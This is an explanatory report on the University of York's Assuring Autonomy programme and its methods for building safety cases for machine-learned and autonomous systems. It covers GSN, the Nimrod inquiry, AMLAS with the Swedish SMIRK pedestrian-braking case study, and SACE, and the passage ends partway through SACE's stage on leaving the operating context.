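# York's Assuring Autonomy programme and its methods for arguing that AI systems are safe

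## The York programme and the idea of a safety case

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research programme at the University of York in England from 2018 to 2023. Its researchers developed methods for showing that robots, autonomous vehicles and other systems built on artificial intelligence are acceptably safe. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) took over the work in April 2024. The university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, have funded both. The main products of the programme and the centre are step-by-step procedures for building a safety case, a form of argument that British industry had used for decades before anyone tried to apply it to neural networks.

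### Why regulators ask for an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case for a ferry in a sheltered harbour therefore does not show that the same ferry is safe in the open sea.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. These industries all had safety rules, but the rules were often prescriptive codes, and a designer or operator could claim safety by satisfying them. Hawkins (2008) wrote in *The Benefits of Assurance Cases* that this approach lacked a systematic and thorough consideration of safety, and its communication to a regulator.

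A safety case requires an operator to find the hazards (the potential sources of harm), explain how each one is controlled, and persuade a regulator who may disagree. A rulebook covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, so an operator can follow it without considering what else might go wrong at a particular plant. The nuclear, offshore energy and railway industries all came to use safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence made them a requirement in its Defence Standard 00-56. Norway, Australia and New Zealand also require them from operators of safety-critical systems, as Sujan and Habli (2023) note in *Changing the patient safety mindset*. Manufacturers of health software for the National Health Service in England have had to submit them since 2013.

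### Goal Structuring Notation

As systems grew more complex, so did their safety cases, and the cost of producing them rose. *Safety Case Development*, an early paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid from York's computer science department, addresses this problem. York's best-known answer was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the safety argument as a diagram. GSN dates from an early-1990s York project called ASAM-II. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, an industry body, now maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

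A small example shows the parts. Hawkins uses a pump that delivers insulin to patients.

- **Claim:** the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- **Context:** a design document fixes which pump this is, and the user's guide fixes what counts as routine. "Adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test, under which an operator keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
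- **Strategy:** take the hazards in the pump's hazard log one at a time. There are three (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), and each gets a claim of its own.
- **Assumption:** the log contains every credible hazard.
- **Evidence:** at the bottom of each branch sits a document such as a fault tree, an analysis that works back from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

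A GSN diagram shows claims as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and items of evidence as circles, with arrows between them. A reader can pick any arrow and ask why the lower shape should support the upper one. The notation offers nothing more, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club says explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, credit the theory behind safety cases to two groups working in the 1990s: Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, which has a rival notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 had broken ordinary arguments down into a claim, the data supporting it, the warrant that connects the two, and the rebuttals that would defeat it. York also borrowed the idea of patterns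 from software engineering. An argument pattern is a reusable outline of a safety argument, with blanks to fill in for a particular system, and York's later methods for AI rely heavily on such patterns. Habli and colleagues admit that very little reuse of patterns has been reported, particularly between organisations, though they attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experience.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

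On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and later became a judge, told a conference of nuclear engineers how that case had come about (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). He said the work went entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. It was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The exercise had taken nearly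 four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of his 2009 report quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He had a dozen complaints about military safety cases in general, including that they were too long, used obscure language, and were written to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. He had also seen GSN diagrams yards long, and he warned that a chart that starts from the goal of proving a system safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

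Much of this criticism is about poor work, which could be fixed by doing the work properly. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised an objection that is harder to answer, because it applies to careful authors too. She argues that the format invites confirmation bias, since someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

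Researchers at York had anticipated some of these problems. In 2008, a year before the inquiry reported, Kelly published a list of seven traps. One was the "apologetic" case, which explains away a defect that should have forced a redesign. Another was the shortage of people able to challenge an argument as well as write one. He and McDermid also advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", never that "the system is safe". Haddon-Cave shared their concerns. He recommended keeping safety cases in a slimmer form, renaming them "risk cases" and having front-line crews help write them. The government promised a new approach to safety cases and accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, his statement on its response.

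The fullest recent reply from York is the method in Hawkins's 2025 paper, which builds the search for counter-evidence into the writing. The developer drafts one level of the argument, stops, and lists the ways in which it could be wrong. For the insulin pump, the design document might not match the pump that leaves the factory. Users might modify the pump or ignore the guide. The hazard log might be incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that it is, because some patients have had allergic reactions to the materials. Each challenge needs an answer before the developer moves down a level. The developer can:

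- rebut the challenge (tests show that the pump is tamper-proof);
- change the system or the argument (the allergy goes into the log and gets its own claim);
- add a separate argument for having confidence in a particular document;
- hand the operator something to demonstrate in service, such as the training of users;
- set up monitoring for trouble that nobody can yet see.

An independent review follows, and a last stage covers updates when the system or its use changes.

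This is a sensible answer to Leveson, but only a partial one. The person who wrote the argument also lists the objections, and people are not reliably good at attacking their own work. Hawkins defends the choice by arguing that leaving all criticism to an outside reviewer at the end lets the developer think only about the positive side, and brings the criticism too late to affect the design. That seems right as far as it goes. The pump example is an illustration, and it can't show whether engineers who follow the method find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

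Safety cases in general also lack good evidence of that kind. In a paper partly funded by the York programme, Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias credible and the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. They warn of a "crisis of legitimacy" if nobody does the studies. Critics propose putting the same effort into detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry instead. Habli and colleagues reply that almost no safety activity has good evidence behind it, since accidents are rare and no company will develop the same system twice for comparison.

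They hypothesise that a clearer and more rigorous argument makes very little difference to the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner, but reduces safety incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They proposed a study to test this but did not carry it out. The hypothesis fits the McDermid Square, an older rule of thumb that a system needs more argument and evidence the less familiar the problem and the solution are. Both are unfamiliar when a machine has learned its behaviour from data and acts on it without a human operator.

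### From the foresight review to the Centre

The money for studying such machines came from the assurance business. Lloyd's Register Foundation owns Lloyd's Register, a company more than 250 years old that inspects and certifies ships, energy plants and other high-risk assets, and the charity lives partly on its profits. In 2016 it asked a panel under David Lane, a professor of autonomous systems at Heriot-Watt University, where its grants could make a difference in robotics. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) carries the date October 2016 on its cover. (The Foundation's current web page puts the year 2018 next to it, which is when the programme began.)

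Most of the panel's recommendations concerned assurance, and one of the problems it described has shaped York's work since. Certification normally means testing a system against a specification, but if part of the system keeps learning in service, what it learns may invalidate the test results. A developer can train the system, then freeze it and test it, but this loses some of what makes learning useful. The panel had no solution for systems that encounter situations nobody anticipated, and asked for a more detailed investigation.

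The University of York won the contract to run the programme and announced it on 9 November 2017, with McDermid as its leader (University of York, 2017). The contract ran from January 2018 for an initial five years, and the programme officially launched on 5 July 2018. Two months later, Kelly's slides, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, listed the open questions: how an assessor can see what a system has learned, and whether anyone can make the safety argument before the system goes into use or must continue it while the system runs. He added that safety engineers had traditionally studied failures, whereas an autonomous system's normal behaviour needs assurance as well. Kelly said the programme had neither the resources nor the expertise to do all this alone, and it passed much of the work to outside "demonstrator" projects.

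By the time it closed in 2023, the programme had funded 26 of those projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The Centre, whose launch was announced on 3 April 2024, gives priority to shipping, health and social care, and cars.

In 2017 the Lloyd's Register Foundation pledged £10m and the university £2m, which Kelly says was for management and leadership. Together these make up the £12m usually quoted for the programme. The Centre describes itself as a £10m partnership, but the Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page lists one grant of £13.9m for 2017 to 2028, so the Foundation can't have put £10m into each phase. The £13.9m is most likely its total for both, made up of the original £10m and about £3.9m for the Centre. If so, roughly £6m of the Centre's £10m comes from the university or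 other partners. This split is an inference from the totals, because neither the Foundation's page nor the Centre's gives a breakdown.

### People, training and buildings

McDermid, a specialist in the safety of software and complex systems, has led the work from the start. He joined the board of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, in 2019, and has given evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy still named him as director in December 2025 and has not mentioned a successor in its 2026 blog posts. Ana MacIntosh, who was in the original team, is director of strategic programmes and oversees the Centre's portfolio of large projects.

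Richard Hawkins was the lead author of York's two main procedures, AMLAS for components that learn from data and SACE for whole autonomous systems. Ibrahim Habli works on safety cases, often in healthcare. In July 2026 he was the contact for a research post with a key focus on how people develop and review safety cases for AI (University of York, *Research Associate/Research Fellow in Safe AI Systems*, 2026). Radu Calinescu works on mathematical verification, including ways to build controllers that are correct by construction even though they rely on a neural network for perception. Simon Burton, who holds the chair of systems safety and is the Centre's business lead, wrote for the programme on automated driving as a complex system. Mark Sujan, a human-factors researcher with a long record in patient safety, joined as chair in safety science in 2024.

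The programme trained more than 1,000 people, partly through a master's module on the safety of autonomy and machine learning. York now trains doctoral students at a separate centre, SAINTS, which began taking applications in December 2023. York was one of 16 universities to win a doctoral training centre for AI from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder.

The Centre has its offices in the Institute for Safe Autonomy, which has laboratories for testing robots on the ground, under water and in the air. The university planned the building in 2019 as a £35m project, and the figure had risen to £45m by the time the University of York (2024) announced its launch. Lloyd's Register Foundation was among the main funders. York researchers have also received funding from UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. According to notices from the Centre for Assuring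 Autonomy, this included more than £3m in October 2020 for a project on systems that can reason about the social and legal effects of their own decisions, and almost £300,000 in March 2022 for two smaller projects.

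## Building the safety case for a machine-learned component

To train a car's neural network to recognise pedestrians, developers collect labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The developers never write down what a pedestrian looks like, so a safety engineer has no specification to test against and no code to review line by line. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a six-stage procedure that developers follow while they build the component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

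| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its operating context and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined context |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones, and the model meets them |
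| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements, development data, internal test data | The model, a development log, internal test results | The development of the model was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, requirements, verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
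| 6. Deployment | The model, system safety requirements, realistic scenarios | Integration test results, a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the working system |

Each stage has its own argument pattern in GSN, and the team finishes the stage by filling in the pattern's placeholders. If something fails at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

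The most detailed public trial came from Sweden. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK. With *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), they published the entire safety case for its learned component, along with the code and data. They worked at the research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies. York's researchers gave them a workshop, but the Swedish team did the work itself.

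SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

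### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK's one system safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In the scoping stage, the team found two ways the system could violate it. In the *missed pedestrian* hazard, the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, who is very likely to die, but the driver can still brake. In *ghost braking*, the car stops for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team made the learned component responsible for both hazards.

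The safety case covered a very small operating context: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

The second stage turns such requirements into ones a developer can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a crossing. At 50 metres, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing "in their correct position". The detector outputs rectangles called bounding boxes, so the developers have to decide what counts as a correct box. In the example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, such as that the detector works whatever the person's pose and across the expected range of lighting.

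SMIRK's main numerical requirements apply to objects less than four seconds from a collision:

- identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres;
- miss no more than 7% within 50 metres;
- produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian in no more than one image;
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres;
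- process at least ten images a second.

Experts from the partner organisations then validated the requirements by inspecting them; the other usual method is simulation. They added that the detector must work whatever the pedestrian's size or appearance.

The 93% figure came from an illustrative example in York's guidance. The Swedish team confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it, but that doesn't show 93% is safe. Paterson and colleagues sketch a better way to derive such a figure, using a detector of stop signs. They start from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames show each sign, and how much room the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement is that the detector be correct in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

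Even so, they allow a false stop sign in up to 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, a detector just inside that limit would report a false sign about every ten seconds, so the car is only safe if downstream software combines frames sensibly. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

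### Four demands on the data

For the third stage, AMLAS borrows from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021), a survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. They asked for data with four properties:

- **Relevant:** the data match the operating context. X-rays from a type of machine that British hospitals don't use are a poor basis for a British diagnostic system.
- **Complete:** the data cover the conditions the system will meet. For 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, that already means 16,856 combinations. Most teams can't cover everything, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter.
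- **Balanced:** no important group is too rare. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were male.
- **Accurate:** the labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

SMIRK's team applied York's 10% rule to the boxes that label pedestrians in the data. They scripted 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, 616 for each of eight animated figures, who cross the road or walk along it at various speeds, angles and distances. In another 100 scenarios, spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders cross the road to try to trigger ghost braking.

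AMLAS then requires three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the development data and check it on the internal test data, but they never see the verification data. The people who collect the verification data are supposed to look for realistic ways to break the model. If developers knew what it contained, they could fix the model's failures on those particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

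The Swedish team split its data by figure. The training data contained two men, one woman and the cylinder. The internal test used another man and woman, with spheres and cones. The team held back a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification, with cubes and pyramids. This split makes verification demanding, but it weakens the claim that the data is balanced. Borg and colleagues calculated the proportions of men, women and children across all eight figures, but the training data included no children.

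### What the unfamiliar-input check cost

The team trained YOLOv5, a standard object detector. In the internal test, it produced 711 false positives and 191 misses in 139,526 images. Adding the check for unfamiliar input cut the false positives to 20 but raised the misses to 212.

The check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests unfamiliar input. Since SMIRK's requirements apply only up to 80 metres, the fair comparison uses the 105,588 images in that range. On those images, the detector alone had 444 false positives, or 0.42%, about four times the limit. Adding the check reduced false positives to 13, which met the requirement, but raised misses from 173 to 193, which seemed an acceptable trade-off.

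Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had taken no part in developing the model, then ran the verification on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with check | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
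| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row doesn't support the verifiers' conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement. The written specification allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

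The check also caused far more misses than it had in the internal test, raising the number within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. Of these 2,762 misses, 2,546 were of men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The check was apparently rejecting him as unlike anything in the training data. The overall limit of 7% was too loose to reveal this problem, and Borg and colleagues do not include it in their log of erroneous behaviour, which covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range.

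The misses also came in runs. If they had been scattered at random, a miss rate of about 2% would have produced two or more misses in roughly 0.4% of five-image sequences, but the actual figure was nearly six times that. A single missed frame loses a tenth of a second, but a run of them can stop the car from braking at all. SMIRK's design makes runs more likely, because once the check rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it.

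AMLAS also allows verification by mathematical proof, but proving something useful is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee of robustness to changes of less than 0.06 in pixel values gives a user little information about how the network will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a more meaningful test: adding simulated fog until the model falls below its requirement, then comparing that level with the fog expected on the road.

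In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead estimate the probability that a model will misclassify a random input, given how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A team would have to ask, for example, how often its cars will meet construction workers. Paterson and colleagues complain that such work doesn't tell developers how to link the safety case to what they do while building the model. The approach looks compatible with AMLAS, which requires numbers but doesn't prescribe how to get them.

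### Back into the car

The deployment stage puts the model into the system and tests the two together. The team tested SMIRK in 38 scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes. They chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. They also ran all 38 again with random changes of up to 10%.

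SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked for the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25 original scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before hitting them. In the second, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid a collision. The car braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker, but four runs are too few to expose a fault that affected about 4% of his images.

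The 2025 version of AMLAS expands this stage. Developers must now list their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and rerun the verification if, for example, the car's computer needs a compressed version of the model. They must also plan to monitor the component in service. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, whose deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

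### Where the argument can fail

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. Its top-level argument includes the explicit assumption that the earlier safety analysis allocated the right requirements to the component. If that analysis was wrong, a team can complete all six stages and show only that the component meets the wrong requirements. Hawkins and colleagues therefore say that nobody should use AMLAS in isolation, and York wrote a separate method, SACE, for the whole system.

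Simulated data are another weak point. Borg and colleagues found that their simulator limited the non-pedestrian examples, because a simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it. They had to add cylinders to the training data before the model could tell people from simple shapes. All the pedestrians shared one radar signature and all the shapes another, so more realistic radar might have changed the system test results.

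The SMIRK team found its metrics confusing and spent a good deal of time agreeing on what they meant. For example, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A badly drawn box around a real pedestrian is therefore a false positive, even though braking for that pedestrian would be right. The team recommends training for anyone who uses the metrics. It also found that choosing the "best" of several trained models involves trade-offs that the whole project should agree on.

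The safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road, because AMLAS requires 34 documents and data sets. The companies were also nervous about liability. To keep the project going, the team had to remove most of the information about which partner had done what, and it acknowledges that this weakens the study.

AMLAS covers one component at a time and applies mainly to *offline supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into use. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative AI.

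### Explanations as evidence

Test results show how often a model is wrong but not why, and York has studied whether explanations of a model's output can help supply the reasons. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli examined a model that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. According to *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), which summarises the study, two kinds of explanation support safety. One ranks the patient's data by their influence on the prediction. The other, a counterfactual, shows how much those data would have to change to alter the prediction. A doctor can use either to judge whether the model is relying on sensible signs.

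An explanation of a model's prediction can also be wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports a lack of concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. Even a correct explanation of one prediction doesn't give an error rate for others. It might have shown SMIRK's developers why the check rejected the construction worker, but they would still have needed to count how often it did so.

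AMLAS limits the role of explanations for similar reasons. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome, and the team must then test it with people. For an eye-disease system that produces a map of the retina, for instance, verifiers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check whether the clinicians can interpret them.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes using explanations as evidence at all five checkpoints of the health service's safety process, from the first search for hazards to monitoring after release. This would give assessors more to examine, but it depends on the explanations accurately reflecting how the model works.

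### Learning by trial and error

York's main recent extension of AMLAS is to *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four demands on data now apply to the situations the software meets while it learns. For example, a simulator has to reproduce the real physics accurately and cover the whole operating context.

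The procedure was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached its destination 60.2% of the time, averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and had collisions in 7.56% of missions, so the developers passed it to the verifiers. The verifiers then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Because the vehicle had failed two requirements, the procedure required the developers to return to the third stage.

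This is how independent verification is meant to work, though the results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 60.2% doesn't show that the true success rate is above 60%, and 57.6% of 250 trials doesn't show that it is below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, and an average of 15.94 steps could include many missions well over 20.

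Others had already applied AMLAS to reinforcement learning. According to Imrie and colleagues, a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues for a small self-driving test vehicle used only three of the stages and covered a component that already existed. Paterson and colleagues report that Festor and colleagues used AMLAS on the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest work came in the first two stages, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their delivery task with a physical robot trained in simulation, which will test whether evidence from a simulator is still valid outside it.

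## Extending the case to the whole system in use

SMIRK could pass its system tests and still hit a pedestrian. Further tests of the neural network would not have exposed this problem, because the fault was in the team's requirements for the whole system. York's work on complete systems starts from the difficulty of getting such requirements right.

### What the specification leaves out

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. It traces the gap to three causes: surroundings too varied to describe in full, systems too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Its authors include an engineer at Bosch, a hospital doctor in Bradford, and a lawyer and a philosopher at York.

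Suppose a parked lorry blocks a lane, and the only way round it crosses a solid white line. A human driver will usually check that the road is clear and go round, even if this breaks a traffic law. If the designers of an autonomous car forbid it to cross solid lines, it will stop, and the driver behind, who expects it to go round, may run into it. If the designers allow exceptions, they have to specify them.

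Suppose the car goes round the lorry and hits a cyclist. Under a principle that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only for what they controlled and could reasonably have understood. The passenger wasn't driving, and the engineers didn't choose this manoeuvre and may be unable to explain why the software produced it. Burton and colleagues call this difficulty in assigning blame the *responsibility gap*.

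The law has a similar *liability gap*. In England, if an employee injures someone through negligent driving at work, the employer has to pay compensation even if it did nothing wrong. But this rule, called vicarious liability, requires a wrongful act by a legal person, and software isn't one. Someone harmed by an autonomous system can sue its manufacturer, but has to prove negligence or a defect. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its control, which can easily happen if the product keeps learning.

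Parliament dealt with this problem for cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the vehicle's insurer liable. The Act does not cover a hospital or warehouse that replaces staff with machines. Burton and colleagues propose a general rule that would treat an autonomous system as a person solely to make its user liable. Without such a rule, they argue, the law encourages employers to replace people with machines even when the machines are more dangerous.

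To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues suggest *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A team of engineers, lawyers and people with experience of city driving would judge particular cases, such as the blocked lane. They would compare these judgements with their moral principles and with what is technically possible, and revise any of them until they fit together. The engineers would then understand better what the car should do, and have a stronger claim to have chosen it. Burton and colleagues only sketch the procedure, and acknowledge that it doesn't settle responsibility for events after the design phase. Porter, Habli and colleagues, some of them from the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA and the missile manufacturer MBDA, address the moral question separately in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of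 Systems*.

### From an office corridor to a set of rules

SACE, York's procedure for whole systems, addresses the semantic gap but not law and ethics, which other methods cover. York first issued it in July 2022. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), has eight stages that run alongside a company's ordinary safety engineering. As in AMLAS, each stage ends with an argument pattern for the developers to fill in. The overall argument has two branches: the system is safe inside its operating context, and it remains safe if it leaves that context.

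A recurring example in the guidance is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. In the first stage, its developers define the operating context, which covers what the robot does by itself (it travels, but a person loads and unloads it), where it works, and what situations it will meet, such as a person approaching the same corner from the other side. A description that includes doors but not their materials will miss translucent doors, which some laser sensors can't detect. But each added detail multiplies the combinations to analyse. No list of situations on a city street can be complete, so developers check theirs against expert reviews, simulations and data from systems already in service.

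The second stage identifies hazardous scenarios by examining the robot's decisions. Developers break each situation into steps and find the points at which the robot has to choose. They then combine what is really there, what the robot has detected, and each action it could take. Here is part of the analysis for an object in the robot's path:

| Object present? | Object detected? | Robot's action | Outcome |
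|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slows down but keeps to its path | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Goes round the object | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

The first row shows that a perfect detector isn't enough, because the robot can detect an object and still hit it. False detections can also be dangerous. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind may run into it. Developers can also consider how bad each outcome would be, since the same robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones.

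In the third stage, developers write a *safe operating concept*, which sets out how the whole system must behave. For example, an autonomous car must keep far enough from the car in front to react if that car suddenly brakes. Requirements for the brakes come later. The concept can also restrict what the system does after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might take its passengers to a safe place, but only at low speed. Developers and operators then check that the concept deals with every hazardous scenario, which should catch a requirement like SMIRK's.

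The concept also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE doesn't supply. Hawkins and colleagues describe a Law Commission consultation that offered three standards for autonomous cars: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won majority support. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has since made the careful and competent driver the standard for Great Britain, but the 2026 edition of SACE still presents the question as open.

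### Where AMLAS fits

In the fourth stage, developers divide the system's safety requirements among its parts. They might work down from a whole car to its sensing system and then to a single camera or detector. At each level, they have to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones.

When a requirement applies to a component that uses machine learning, SACE refers developers to AMLAS. For the office robot, a rule against hitting people might become a requirement that the detector find them at a certain distance. That requirement goes into the first stage of AMLAS, and the completed AMLAS argument supports the claim that the robot as a whole follows its safe operating concept.

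*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods that connect SACE to AMLAS. SAUS is for finding ways the system's picture of its surroundings could be wrong. SADA is for finding decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect, as in the first row of the table.

In SADA, designers can use mathematical methods to generate a controller that allows for uncertainty, a subject Calinescu has worked on. If the system includes a neural classifier, they can put its error rates into a model of the whole system and search for a controller that meets the safety requirements despite those errors. The result is only as reliable as the error rates. A controller designed around the error rates from SMIRK's internal test, for example, would have relied too heavily on the detector, which missed far more pedestrians in verification.

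The fifth stage covers the design, including backup components and monitors that check the system's behaviour while it runs. A backup helps only if it differs from the original, because identical components fail under the same conditions. In the sixth stage, developers work upwards from the parts and ask what would happen if each one failed. They use prompts such as "erroneous but credible" and "part of" (the system detects only part of an object). In one example, a shuttle's cameras work poorly in low, bright sunlight, so it might drive too close to the footpath. In another, the office robot's detector misses translucent walls, and the developers add a different type of sensor. They must then repeat the analysis, since the change may introduce new failures.

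### Leaving the operating context

A system can leave its operating context suddenly or gradually, so the seventh stage of SACE covers how the system recognises and crosses the boundary and what it does on the other side. A flash flood can put an autonomous car outside its operating context without warning. A farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow may have no clear way to tell when sleet has become snow.

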